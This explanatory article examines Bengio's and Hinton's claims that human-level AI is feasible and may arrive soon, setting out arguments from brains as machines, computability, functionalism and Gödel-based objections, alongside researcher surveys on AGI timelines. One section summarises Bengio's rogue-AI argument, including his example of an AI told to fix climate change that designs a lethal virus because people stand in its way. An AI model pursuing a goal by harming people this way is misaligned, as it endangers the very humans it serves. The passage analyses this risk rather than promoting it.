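# The brain as a machine and the shortened AI timelines of Hinton and Bengio

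## The two claims: human-level AI is possible, and it may be near

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Computer scientists have long asked whether anyone can build it and how soon. These questions reached the public in 2023, when Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern AI, concluded that it might arrive within years or a couple of decades and might be dangerous. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published on 22 May, Bengio (2023) laid out the danger as a chain of definitions, hypotheses and claims. The chain starts with the argument that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because brains are machines. Whether it is possible is easily confused with how soon it might come, which is a separate question.

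### The people and the technology

Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and founded Mila, Quebec's AI institute. Hinton taught at the University of Toronto and worked for years at Google. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University who was then chief AI scientist at Facebook. The ACM, the professional association that gives the award, credited the three with "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing" (ACM, 2019). But when Hinton began his graduate work at Edinburgh in 1972, the idea of reaching AI through networks that mimic the brain was in disrepute, according to *Neural Net Worth* in Communications of the ACM.

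A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number to the next layer. A "deep" network has many layers. The method takes its name from nerve cells, which the units loosely resemble.

The network's weights come from training; nobody sets them by hand. The network processes an example, and a scoring rule measures how far its output is from the right one. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all of them slightly. After a great many repetitions, the network does well on examples it was not trained on.

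A large language model (LLM) is a big neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. To predict well across much of the internet, it has to learn grammar, many facts and some patterns of argument. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is an LLM trained further to answer requests.

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), his July statement to a US Senate subcommittee, Bengio explained that he chose neural networks as a student in the 1980s. He had a hunch that a few scientific principles explain intelligence, much as a few principles underlie physics. If so, the same principles should hold for brains and computers. That hunch is close to the premise of his 2023 post that the brain is a machine.

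### Bengio's argument in outline

A "potentially rogue AI", in Bengio's definition, is an autonomous AI system, one that acts without people checking each step, which "could behave in ways that would be catastrophically harmful" to a large share of humanity. "Could" matters here. The definition is about what the system is able to do, and a system can meet it without ever harming anyone. The argument then runs as follows, with the first line in Bengio's own words and the rest in paraphrase:

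- Hypothesis 1: "Human-level intelligence is possible because brains are biological machines."
- Hypothesis 2: A computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, because it could also copy itself, pool what the copies learned and take in far more data.
- Claim 1: If both hypotheses hold, people could build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals on its own.
- Claim 2: Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
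- Claim 3: If both hypotheses hold, people could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew the principles behind superintelligence.

In Hypothesis 1, "possible" means possible in machines. Bengio argues that since biologists agree the brain is a complex machine, anyone who worked out the principles that make it intelligent should be able to build something equally or more intelligent. He thought people could resist this conclusion only by believing in a supernatural ingredient or by rejecting computational functionalism, the view that a mind's capacities depend on the computations and causal relations it carries out, regardless of the material.

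Claim 1 follows from combining the superintelligence that the two hypotheses allow with reinforcement learning. This technique trains a system by rewarding it for good results, and systems trained this way already pursued goals in 2023, though not very capably.

Unlike Claim 1, Bengio drew Claim 2 from his definitions and not from the hypotheses. He calls an AI "potentially rogue" if it has the means to do enormous harm, and an AI smarter than every human, with goals that don't protect humans, has those means. In his example, an AI instructed to fix climate change designs a virus that kills much of the population, because people are the main obstacle and the instructions were vague about what counts as harm. Claim 2 could be true even if nobody could ever build such a system, but its importance depends on Claim 1, and therefore on both hypotheses.

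To reach Claim 3, Bengio needed only one more premise, that alignment (making an AI's goals match what people intend) can fail. Researchers had found alignment difficult for two decades, so failure is clearly possible. He also granted the obvious objection that people won't necessarily build a rogue AI just because they could. He answered with scenarios in which someone with genocidal aims builds one on purpose, or competing companies and armies build one by mistake.

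Bengio has since edited the post's summary slightly, but its hypotheses and claims still match the copy that a reader posted to the online forum LessWrong the day after publication, as *Yoshua Bengio: How Rogue AIs may Arise*. In the 2023 summary he described rogue AIs as goal-driven without qualification, and he now limits that description to the most likely cases.

### Feasibility and timing

None of the five statements contains a date. Claim 3 comes closest with "as soon as", but that ties the danger to a discovery, whenever it happens. The urgency comes from the summary at the top of the post, where Bengio judged superintelligence to be "closer than most people expected just a year ago". In the same summary, he explains the new concern about LLMs by saying that brains are biological machines and that researchers have made great progress in reproducing parts of what brains do. He puts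 both facts in one sentence that reads like a single thought, and public discussion has tended to treat them that way.

The feasibility claim is that nothing prevents people from building human-level AI. The timing claim is that they may do it within years or a few decades. Evidence for one is mostly not evidence for the other. Feasibility depends on what brains are and what computers can do, and a new product provides little evidence about either. Timing depends on how quickly methods improve, how much money and computing power go into them, and how many discoveries are still missing. A single product can considerably change someone's estimate of the timing, as ChatGPT changed Bengio's.

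Bengio separated the two claims a month after the post, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. He answers an imaginary sceptic who objects that human-level AI may be decades or centuries away, if it ever comes. He first discusses the pace of research and gives a range of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence. He then turns to whether such AI is possible at all, and here he argues from brains and gives no dates. Scientists agree that brains are biological machines, he writes, and there is "no evidence of inherent impossibility" in building machines at least as intelligent. The fact that nobody has found a barrier does not prove that none exists.

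A person can easily believe that human-level AI is possible and still think it is far off. Bengio did for most of his career. He told the senators that he had expected it to take a few decades to a century, though he was working all along on the principles that would make it possible. According to the same testimony, LeCun had also moved to an estimate of a few years to a couple of decades, but thought the field still lacked the principles of reasoning. Someone who accepts that human-level AI is possible could expect that gap to take one year to close, or fifty.

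The reverse case is less tidy. Anyone who expects human-level AI by 2040 has to think it possible, so the timing claim can't do without feasibility altogether. It can do without the brain, though. A forecaster may extend a trend in test scores and never ask what a neuron does. It is also coherent to have serious doubts about feasibility and still have a short timeline (an estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive). The arithmetic is simple:

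chance of arrival by 2040 = chance that it is possible × chance of arrival by 2040 if it is possible

Knowing that someone believes human-level AI is possible reveals very little about when they expect it. As an invented example, suppose one person gives it even odds of being possible, but thinks that if it is possible, current methods are 80% likely to achieve it by 2040. This person's overall probability of human-level AI by 2040 is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. Someone else could be certain that it is possible and put the chance of arrival by 2040 at 10%, a quarter of the doubter's figure.

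Researchers seem to disagree less about whether human-level AI is possible than about when it will arrive. The news site Cybernews polled 103 of them online in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported the results. Only 3.9% thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was impossible to build. Answers on timing varied widely, with 22.3% saying AGI already existed, 24.3% expecting it within two years, and 19.4% in three to five. A small online poll is poor evidence about the whole field, and the exact percentages are unreliable. But the small sample is less likely to explain why respondents nearly agreed on feasibility and disagreed widely on timing.

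### What the date is a date for

Some of that scatter probably arises because AGI has no agreed definition. The Cybernews poll used a fairly loose one, a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. That makes it less surprising that a fifth of the respondents thought somebody had already built such a system.

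Bengio defines human-level AI as a system "comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks". Superintelligence is a higher bar. In his May post it means AI that is smarter than humans across the board, and in the Cybernews poll it meant only systems well beyond the best human experts in a wide range of fields. "Superhuman", which Bengio uses in the FAQ for an AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks, falls somewhere in between. He gave nearly the same range of dates for superhuman AI in June 2023 as for human-level AI in July. That makes sense if AI soon surpasses the human level after reaching it, which is roughly what Hypothesis 2 would lead one to expect. But a reader who quotes his numbers still needs to check whether they refer to human-level or superhuman AI.

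Forecasts of human-level AI can differ by decades depending on how it is defined. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It gave a 50% chance by 2116 of "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

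The gap is 69 years, though in theory there should hardly be one. A job is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do the jobs too, or very nearly. The time needed for deployment doesn't explain the gap, at least for respondents who followed the survey's instructions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes full automation as a milestone that requires economic deployment as well as capability, but both definitions in the survey included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

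Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point to differences in how they asked. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. This exercise plausibly leads to later dates, since it makes people think of hard cases. The form of the question mattered a lot even when the definition stayed the same. Respondents who had to name a year for a given probability of high-level machine intelligence put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who had to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

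A later round of the survey, answered by 1,580 respondents in December 2024, had the same gap. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the 50% dates as 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. Both dates are earlier than in the earlier round, but they are still 56 years apart.

Bengio's threshold is lower than either of these. "Most cognitive tasks" leaves out the hardest tasks and physical work such as wiring a house, and it doesn't require the machine to be cheaper than a person. Much of the gap between his estimate of a couple of decades and the survey date of 2116 may therefore come from these different thresholds, not from different views of how fast AI is moving.

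## The steps from "the brain is a machine" to "a computer can match it"

In Bengio's first hypothesis, the word "because" has to cover every step from biological brains to intelligent computers. In full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain is wholly physical.
2. Whatever the brain does that matters for intelligence is computable, which means that a computer with enough time and memory could work it out.
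3. The ability goes with the computation and not with the tissue, so anything that carries out the same computation is just as intelligent.
4. Some computer program therefore has human-level intelligence.

The conclusion is only that such a program exists. Mathematicians have proved that the first player can always win at the board game Hex, though on large boards nobody knows how. Likewise, a program with human-level intelligence could exist without anyone ever finding it, or it could need more computing power than anyone can afford.

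### The brain is wholly physical

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) defines a machine as any complex system of parts that follow laws and interact in lawful ways. The heart and the liver are machines by this definition, and he sees nothing in biology or physics to suggest that the brain is an exception.

For certain operations, surgeons cool a patient so deeply that the brain's electrical activity stops for a long period, yet the patient still has long-term memories afterwards. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of*, take this as a sign that such memories are stored in stable physical structures rather than in ongoing electrical activity.

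Someone who denies that the brain is wholly physical needs a nonphysical cause that changes what the body does. At least one neuron would have to fire when the physical forces acting on it would not have made it fire. Believing that consciousness is nonphysical isn't enough. Chalmers has some sympathy for that belief, but he still thinks human-level AI is possible because the evidence so far suggests that the brain is mechanical, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. He adds that even if a nonphysical cause did exist, people might be able to reproduce it artificially, so the sceptic also needs a reason why they couldn't.

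### What brains do is computable

Alan Turing gave the standard definition of "computable" in 1936. He imagined a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite list of instructions, such as "in state 4, on reading a 1, write a 0, move left and go to state 7". Each list defines a different machine, but Turing showed that one of them, the universal machine, can carry out any other machine's computation if its tape holds that machine's instructions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the universal machine contains the basic logic of the all-purpose digital computer. A laptop is in effect a universal machine with a long but finite tape.

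Turing and the logician Alonzo Church each arrived at what is now the Church–Turing thesis, which is that a Turing machine can do any calculation a person could do by following rules mechanically. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, point out that in Turing's day "computers" were people who did sums by rote, and that the original thesis had nothing to do with physics. It therefore doesn't establish what neurons can do. Philosophers have often used the thesis to argue that minds compute, but Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examined the most prominent of these arguments and concluded that the thesis gives them no support.

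The argument about brains needs a claim about physical objects, which philosophers call the physical Church–Turing thesis. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, separated a modest version from a bold one. On the modest version, a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system can compute. On the bold version, a Turing machine can compute anything that a physical system *does*, whether or not the system is computing. Piccinini doesn't think that planets compute their orbits, for example, so only the bold version applies to them.

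He defends the modest version and makes it safer by adding the condition that a physical process counts only if a finite observer could use it to get the values of the function they want. But the modest version covers the brain only if the brain is a computing system, which a sceptic is likely to dispute. Under the bold version, the brain is a physical system, so a computer can simulate it whether or not it is a computing system. Bengio's argument therefore needs the bold version or something close to it.

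A neuron's voltage varies continuously, so its exact value may have endless digits, and a Turing machine can't take in most such numbers. Copeland and Shagrir therefore state the bold version as the claim that a universal machine can simulate any finite physical system to any specified accuracy. For example, no machine can add two endless, patternless decimals exactly, but it can get the sum right to within a billionth if it has each number to within half a billionth.

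Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody knows whether the bold version is true. Near a huge rotating black hole, general relativity may allow a computer to run forever while an observer elsewhere waits an hour for the answer. This arrangement could determine whether any given program ever stops, which no Turing machine can do in general. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found that the standard wave equation can turn computable starting conditions into uncomputable results. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky replied that such intricate conditions would hardly arise in nature, and that physicists never get beyond a few decimal digits of accuracy. Randomness is also a problem for the bold version, since Church proved in 1940 that an infinite, truly random sequence is uncomputable.

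The brain is a much easier case than the whole of physics. It weighs about a kilogram and a half, runs for a century or so and contains no black holes. Any random events in it are finite in number, and a program could imitate their statistics with a random-number generator, though not their exact sequence. Copeland and Shagrir separately treat the possibility that some questions about a system's unlimited future have no computable answer. That possibility matters little here, because a program that simulates a person has to produce the next thought, not work out whether the person would ever think of a particular joke if they lived forever.

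So the argument about brains would still hold even if the bold version failed somewhere else in the universe. Copeland and Shagrir say that the known laws of physics generally produce computable functions. Anyone who accepts that the brain is wholly physical but denies that its work is computable has to find an uncomputable process in nature and show that the brain relies on it, as the physicist Roger Penrose has tried to do.

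### One neuron, worked by hand

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest models in neuroscience, and it shows what computing a cell's behaviour involves. Incoming current raises the voltage across the cell's membrane while some of the charge leaks away. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse and starts again from rest. Between pulses the voltage V follows this equation:

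τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

V_rest is the resting voltage, I is the current and R is the membrane's resistance. RI is how far the current would eventually raise the voltage if the neuron never fired. The time constant τ sets how fast the voltage responds.

Take a resting voltage of −70 millivolts (mV), a threshold of −55 mV, a τ of 10 milliseconds (ms) and a steady current for which RI is 20 mV. A digital computer can't follow a continuous change, so it moves in small jumps, here of 2 ms:

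new V = old V + (2/10) × [−(old V + 70) + 20]

At rest the bracket equals 20, so the first jump raises the voltage by 4 mV, to −66. Then the bracket equals 16, and the voltage rises by 3.2 mV, to −62.8. The leak grows as the voltage climbs, so the rises get smaller. The table shows the whole run and two cruder runs in which the program rounds the voltage after every jump.

| Time (ms) | V without rounding (mV, to two decimals) | V rounded to 0.1 mV | V rounded to 1 mV |
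|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −70.00 | −70.0 | −70 |
| 2 | −66.00 | −66.0 | −66 |
| 4 | −62.80 | −62.8 | −63 |
| 6 | −60.24 | −60.2 | −60 |
| 8 | −58.19 | −58.2 | −58 |
| 10 | −56.55 | −56.6 | −56 |
| 12 | −55.24 | −55.3 | −55, fires |
| 14 | −54.19, fires | −54.2, fires | |

Solving the equation exactly with calculus gives a firing time of 13.86 ms. The program gives 14 ms, or 13.8 ms with jumps of 0.1 ms. Shorter jumps get closer still, which is what simulation "to any specified accuracy" means. Rounding to a tenth of a millivolt doesn't change when the neuron fires, but rounding to whole millivolts makes it fire one jump too early.

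A program can safely leave out the tenth decimal place of a neuron's voltage, because real neurons are too noisy for any other part of the brain to use it reliably. The channels that let charge through the membrane open and close partly at random. Suppose this noise changes the voltage by half a millivolt (an invented figure). Just before firing, the voltage in the example climbs by about half a millivolt per millisecond, so the noise shifts the pulse by about a millisecond either way. Given the same current twice, the neuron might fire at 13 ms and then at 15.

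The program only has to keep its own errors well below the noise. The leak helps because every jump shrinks earlier errors by a fifth. If the program rounds to the nearest hundredth of a millivolt, each jump adds an error of at most 0.005 mV, and the total can never exceed 0.025 mV, a twentieth of the assumed noise. Rest and threshold are 1,500 hundredths of a millivolt apart, so eleven binary digits are enough to represent every step between them.

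Some physical systems, however, amplify small errors. Copeland and Shagrir describe an idealised particle bouncing between mirrors, where any error in its position doubles with each round. Networks of neurons may amplify errors too, since a tiny difference at the threshold decides whether a cell sends a pulse, and that pulse affects other cells. A simulation might then soon diverge from the brain it copied, but so would a rerun of the brain itself, because the network also amplifies the brain's own noise. A person's ability to do long division persists from day to day despite this noise, so it should also survive rounding errors that are much smaller.

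That reasoning assumes the jitter is noise. If some of it carries information the brain uses, a program would have to reproduce that part more precisely. Finite precision is probably enough, but the neuron example doesn't prove it.

The model also leaves out most of a neuron. It has no branches where inputs could combine, and it doesn't learn. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues list physical changes that might store long-term memories, including new synapses (the contacts between neurons), chemical changes inside the cell, changes in ion channels that make a neuron easier or harder to excite, and changes in the insulation around nerve fibres and the mesh of molecules around the cell. Few of these changes have any counterpart in the equation.

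Several of these omitted features could be added as further equations. The threshold could drift with experience, and thicker insulation could shorten the delay before a pulse arrives. Leaving them out makes the model crude, and adding them would make the program larger and need more computation, but the omissions give no reason to think that the brain's work is uncomputable. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues connected simulated integrate-and-fire neurons according to the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, and even this crude model partly reproduced how the fly feeds. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note, however, that feeding is instinctive and that the model didn't recover anything an individual fly had learned.

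### The ability goes with the computation

The third premise is that simulating intelligence produces real intelligence, just as a program that simulates a calculator really adds. This isn't true of everything, since a simulated storm produces no actual rain.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the classic case in the 1960s that mental states don't depend on a particular material. In "Minds and Machines" (1960), he compared them with the states of a Turing machine. An engineer can fully specify such a state by what the machine does in it and which state comes next, without saying whether the machine is made of brass or transistors. In "Psychological Predicates" (1967), he used this idea to argue against the theory that pain is a particular state of the brain. He assumed that octopuses feel pain. If the theory were right, a mammal and an octopus in pain would have to share some physical and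 chemical state despite their very different brains, which he thought unlikely.

Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state, defined by its role, such as following injury, combining with other states and leading to avoidance. Philosophers call this view functionalism. It allows the same mental state to occur in different materials, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Computational functionalism adds that these roles are computations. Putnam gave up the view in the 1980s.

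Animals are only limited evidence for multiple realizability. Crows lack the layered cortex of mammals and still make tools and solve puzzles, so intelligence doesn't depend on that layout. But crows, octopuses and people all think with neurons, and until recently nobody had an example of general problem-solving in anything without biological neurons.

Chalmers stipulates that intelligence is measured entirely by behaviour, including what a system would do in other circumstances. This makes the third premise close to trivial, because a program that produces the same outputs as a person from the same inputs is then equally intelligent, whatever it may lack inside. Searle (2002) thinks it obvious that a computer could simulate the brain's operations, and equally obvious that running the right program doesn't guarantee a mind. Both views are compatible with the claim that a program could do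 everything a person does.

The argument about rogue AI depends on how the AI behaves. The virus in Bengio's climate example would be just as deadly if the AI that designed it understood nothing in Searle's sense. Bengio therefore doesn't need to include "even our consciousness" in computational functionalism, and his first hypothesis would be much easier to defend if he left consciousness out.

### Copying a brain and understanding one

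Chalmers's "emulation argument" covers nearly the same ground as the four steps, but he makes a forecast of it. In paraphrase:

- The human brain is a machine.
- People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
- If they emulate it, there will be AI.
- So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. "Before long" means within centuries. "Defeaters" are anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a ban.

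Chalmers's first premise matches the claim that the brain is physical. He bases the second partly on the claim that computers can simulate physical processes at the smallest scale as closely as anyone likes, and partly on the steady progress of science, so it is both a computability claim and a prediction. The third follows almost by definition if intelligence is measured by behaviour. His argument could survive even if the computability claim failed, because it doesn't require the artificial system to be a computer. If brains relied on an uncomputable quantum process, engineers might build a device that relied on the same process. Bengio's argument could not be saved in this way, because it appeals to universal Turing machines.

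A larger difference is that Chalmers's argument doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence. People could copy the parts of a brain and their interactions without knowing why the whole is intelligent. Bengio's argument requires people to work out the principles of intelligence, and a mechanical brain doesn't guarantee that any are simple enough to find. Intelligence might be a jumble of evolved tricks, in which case Bengio's hunch as a student that a few principles explain it would be wrong, but a faithful copy of a brain would still work. The fact that brains are machines therefore supports Chalmers's conclusion more directly than Bengio's.

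When Bengio introduces Hypothesis 2, he also changes Hypothesis 1, restating it as "we understand principles that can give rise to human-level learning abilities". That is a claim about the state of science, and it could be false long after people had good reason to accept that human-level AI is possible. Perhaps this was just a loose paraphrase, since Claim 3 applies only once the principles are known. Still, a reader can agree that brains are machines without agreeing that anyone understands them.

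Copying the brain also has a drawback for Bengio's argument, which goes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Chalmers points out that past a certain point, a more accurate copy of a brain is no smarter. To get something smarter, people would have to run the copy faster, link many copies together, modify it or learn enough from it to design something else.

Chalmers gives a second argument, which doesn't depend on brains being computable. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and faster. He concedes that the argument would fail if evolution needed enormous luck or a history too complex to repeat. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

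### Are there only two ways to say no?

If "possible" means only that a suitable program exists, Bengio is nearly right that sceptics must either appeal to the supernatural or deny computational functionalism. To reject the conclusion, they have to deny one of the three premises. Denying that the brain is wholly physical is roughly Bengio's supernatural option, although a nonphysical process needn't be supernatural and could follow laws as regular as gravity's. Denying either of the other premises means denying computational functionalism.

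But "denying computational functionalism" covers views that have little in common. Penrose thinks that brains do something no computer can do, which would rule out a program that matches people. Searle objects that computing isn't enough for a mind, which doesn't rule out any behaviour. *Biostasis*, a review of research on preserving and reviving people, reports that some researchers believe an emulation would need the same causal interactions between its parts as a biological brain has, which might take neuromorphic hardware (chips that physically imitate neurons). These researchers reject computational functionalism but can still expect people to build a machine with human-level intelligence. Chalmers, who leans towards dualism about consciousness but accepts AI, doesn't fit Bengio's division either, and neither do the biologists who deny that organisms are machines without believing in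 anything supernatural.

The division fails outright if "possible" means that people could build a computer that matches the brain. A convinced functionalist can believe that the necessary program exists but is too large to run or too complicated for anyone to discover. Bengio eventually needs this stronger meaning because his claims are about what people could build.

He also calls computational functionalism "the basic hypothesis behind computer science", which overstates what someone must give up to deny it. Computer scientists rely on the fact that a program gives the same results on any machine that runs it correctly. Whether minds are programs is a separate question, as Piccinini's criticism of the arguments from the Church–Turing thesis implies, so Searle can reject computational functionalism without rejecting any theorem in computer science.

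### How much consensus is there?

Bengio reports a "general consensus" among scientists about Hypothesis 1 and attributes it to the agreement among biologists. But biologists could all agree that brains are machines and still disagree about computability or functionalism. Surveys of philosophers and neuroscientists give some idea of where agreement ends.

For *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) invited 7,685 philosophers to take an online survey in the autumn of 2020. Most were from English-speaking countries, and the rest publish in English. The survey was completed by 1,785 of them (23%). On the mind, 51.9% accepted or leaned towards physicalism and 32.1% towards non-physicalism. About a thousand answered a question on theories of consciousness, and functionalism was the most common answer at 33.0%, compared with 22.0% for dualism.

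These figures mostly don't measure Bengio's hypothesis, though they would count against it if they did. Some non-physicalists, such as Chalmers, think that something about consciousness is nonphysical but still expect the brain to behave mechanically. The question on functionalism was about consciousness, not intelligence. The answers to it do count against the part of Bengio's definition that concerns consciousness, which he could do without. The third of philosophers who favored functionalism were the largest group, but that is far from a consensus that consciousness is just computation.

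Several other questions were related, but none was about whether a computer can match human abilities. Asked about Searle's "Chinese room", in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions by following a program, 67.1% said there was no understanding and 17.8% said there was, but everyone in that debate assumes that the answers are good. Bourget and Chalmers also asked whether someone would survive having their brain replaced with a digital emulation, which is a question about identity, and 54.2% said the person would die while 27.5% said they would survive. On consciousness, 39.2% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 26.8% rejected it.

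Neuroscientists are closer to the scientists Bengio had in mind. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. The group consisted of 33 experts on how the brain stores memories and 279 people who had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Only 12.1% of the experts they reached responded, despite the offer of a $75 gift card, and only 7.3% of the conference group, who were offered $20 cards. About a quarter of those who began the survey didn't finish it.

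Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and their strengths, rather than molecular details. They were more divided on whether scientists could in theory read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain's structure, down to its molecules, with 45.6% saying yes and 32.1% no. Many thought that reading a memory would also require recordings of the brain in action (46.5%) or information about the animal's experiences (43.0%). Only 5.2% thought that quantum-level measurements would be necessary.

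The questions on whole brain emulation are closest to Bengio's hypothesis. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues defined it as a digital version of a brain that has the same internal causal structure as the original and behaves indistinguishably from it. By Chalmers's behavioural standard, such a copy of a person would have human-level intelligence. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of emulating a roundworm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. Only 10.3% of respondents thought the chance of ever emulating a human was below 10%.

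Respondents were less confident about copying a particular animal from its preserved brain. Their median estimate of the chance that an emulation could in theory reproduce that animal's long-term memories was 40%, or 62% if researchers had also recorded from its brain cells while it was alive. Reproducing memories is a much harder test than reproducing intelligence, because an emulated person could forget every password and holiday and still be as clever as before.

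The sample probably favours emulation. Many COSYNE attendees model brains on computers for a living, so they may find emulation more natural than other biologists do. Zeleznikow-Johnston has also written a book in favour of preserving brains, although the invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory.

One result suggests caution about anyone's impression of a consensus, including Bengio's. Respondents estimated the chance that a preserved brain would retain readable memories, then guessed their colleagues' estimates. Their guesses correlated closely with their own estimates (0.76), even though those estimates clustered around 10% and 75%. Many scientists apparently assumed that their colleagues agreed with them.

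Neither survey team asked whether a computer could in principle match human intelligence, which is the question that would test Bengio's claim. They also did not ask whether the brain is a machine or whether everything it does is computable. The Cybernews poll comes closer, but its respondents were AI researchers, not the biologists whose agreement Bengio cited.

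## Arguments that brains do something computers cannot

Most well-known opponents of Bengio's first hypothesis agree with him that the physical brain produces thought. They dispute that what the brain does is computable, or that anything performing the same computation would have the same ability. Neither objection by itself rules out human-level AI. Even if brains do something uncomputable, a program might match people at most cognitive tasks without exactly modeling anyone's mind.

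### Gödel's theorem and human mathematicians

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent formal system can prove all the truths of arithmetic. A formal system is a list of axioms plus rules for deriving further statements from them, all precise enough that a computer could check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed how to write a sentence G, purely in terms of whole numbers, that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence".

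Suppose the system proved G. It could then prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof is arithmetic once numbers stand for the symbols. But G is the statement that no such proof exists, so the system would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, which means G is true. Gödel's second theorem follows from the first and shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

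Lucas (1961) concluded in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that no mind is a machine. A computer that produces truths of arithmetic has a limited number of starting assumptions and kinds of operation, so its possible outputs correspond to the theorems of some formal system. That system has a sentence G that the computer can't produce. A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true, and so can do something the computer can't.

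Engineers could add G to the computer's axioms, but the result would be a different computer with its own G. They could also add a routine that generates such sentences endlessly, but there would still be one that the enlarged computer couldn't produce. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must name a definite machine, and Lucas then finds a truth that it can't produce.

If Lucas is right, what brains do is not computable, and Bengio's argument fails at that step. Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that if mathematical insight is uncomputable and mathematicians' brains are physical, then some physical process in the brain must be uncomputable too.

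The weak point is the claim that a mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and Putnam had already pointed out in "Minds and Machines" (1960) that the machine can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician also has to know that the system is consistent. That seems safe to assume for school arithmetic, but a program that reproduced a mathematician's brain might run to billions of lines, and nobody could tell by reading it whether it would ever contradict itself.

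Lucas answered the objection that people may be inconsistent by arguing that they are fallible instead. They give up a contradiction once they find it, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. He thought people could therefore reasonably assert their own consistency on informal grounds. But resolving to remove contradictions doesn't guarantee that none remain. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common sense and still turned out to be inconsistent. And if informal grounds are good enough for a mathematician, Lucas needs to explain why a computer couldn't rely on them too.

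The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied in 1962 that people have the same limitation. He offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Other people can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. Nobody would conclude from this that other people have a mental power Lucas lacked.

According to *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995), Penrose made a more careful case, first arguing that no system we could *know* to be sound (to prove only truths) captures human reasoning. Chalmers accepts this, but it leaves open the possibility that people reason according to a sound system they cannot recognise as sound. Penrose found that incredible, because people could inspect and confirm the system's axioms and rules one at a time.

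But a program that simulated a whole brain would take in a statement, compute and output "yes" or "no", without deriving its answer from explicit axioms and rules. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but Chalmers points out that each rule might then be about as complicated as the original program. People could rely on such a rule all their lives without being able to check it.

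Penrose had another argument, which Chalmers considers much better and thinks most commentators missed. Suppose a mathematician learned that a system F exactly captured her reasoning. She is sure that her reasoning is sound, so she knows that F is sound. If she adds to F the fact that it captures her reasoning, the enlarged system must also be sound, because adding a truth to a sound system keeps it sound. She can therefore see that the enlarged system's Gödel sentence is true. But now that she knows F captures her reasoning, her reasoning is the enlarged system, which can't prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concluded from this contradiction that F never captured her reasoning.

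Chalmers replies that the same contradiction appears without F. His argument, developed in discussion with Daryl McCullough, uses a sentence S that means "I do not believe this sentence" and assumes the mathematician is certain that she never believes a contradiction.

1. If she believed S, she would also believe that she believed it.
2. But S says that she doesn't believe it, so she would believe a contradiction.
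3. She is certain that she never does, so she concludes that she doesn't believe S.
4. That is what S says, so she now believes S, and with it the contradiction.

None of these steps involves a computer or a formal system. The problem comes from her certainty that her own reasoning is sound, which Penrose's argument also requires. Chalmers therefore concludes that people may well reason soundly but can't be completely certain that they do. This seems right, and it removes the best reason anyone has offered for thinking that human thought is uncomputable.

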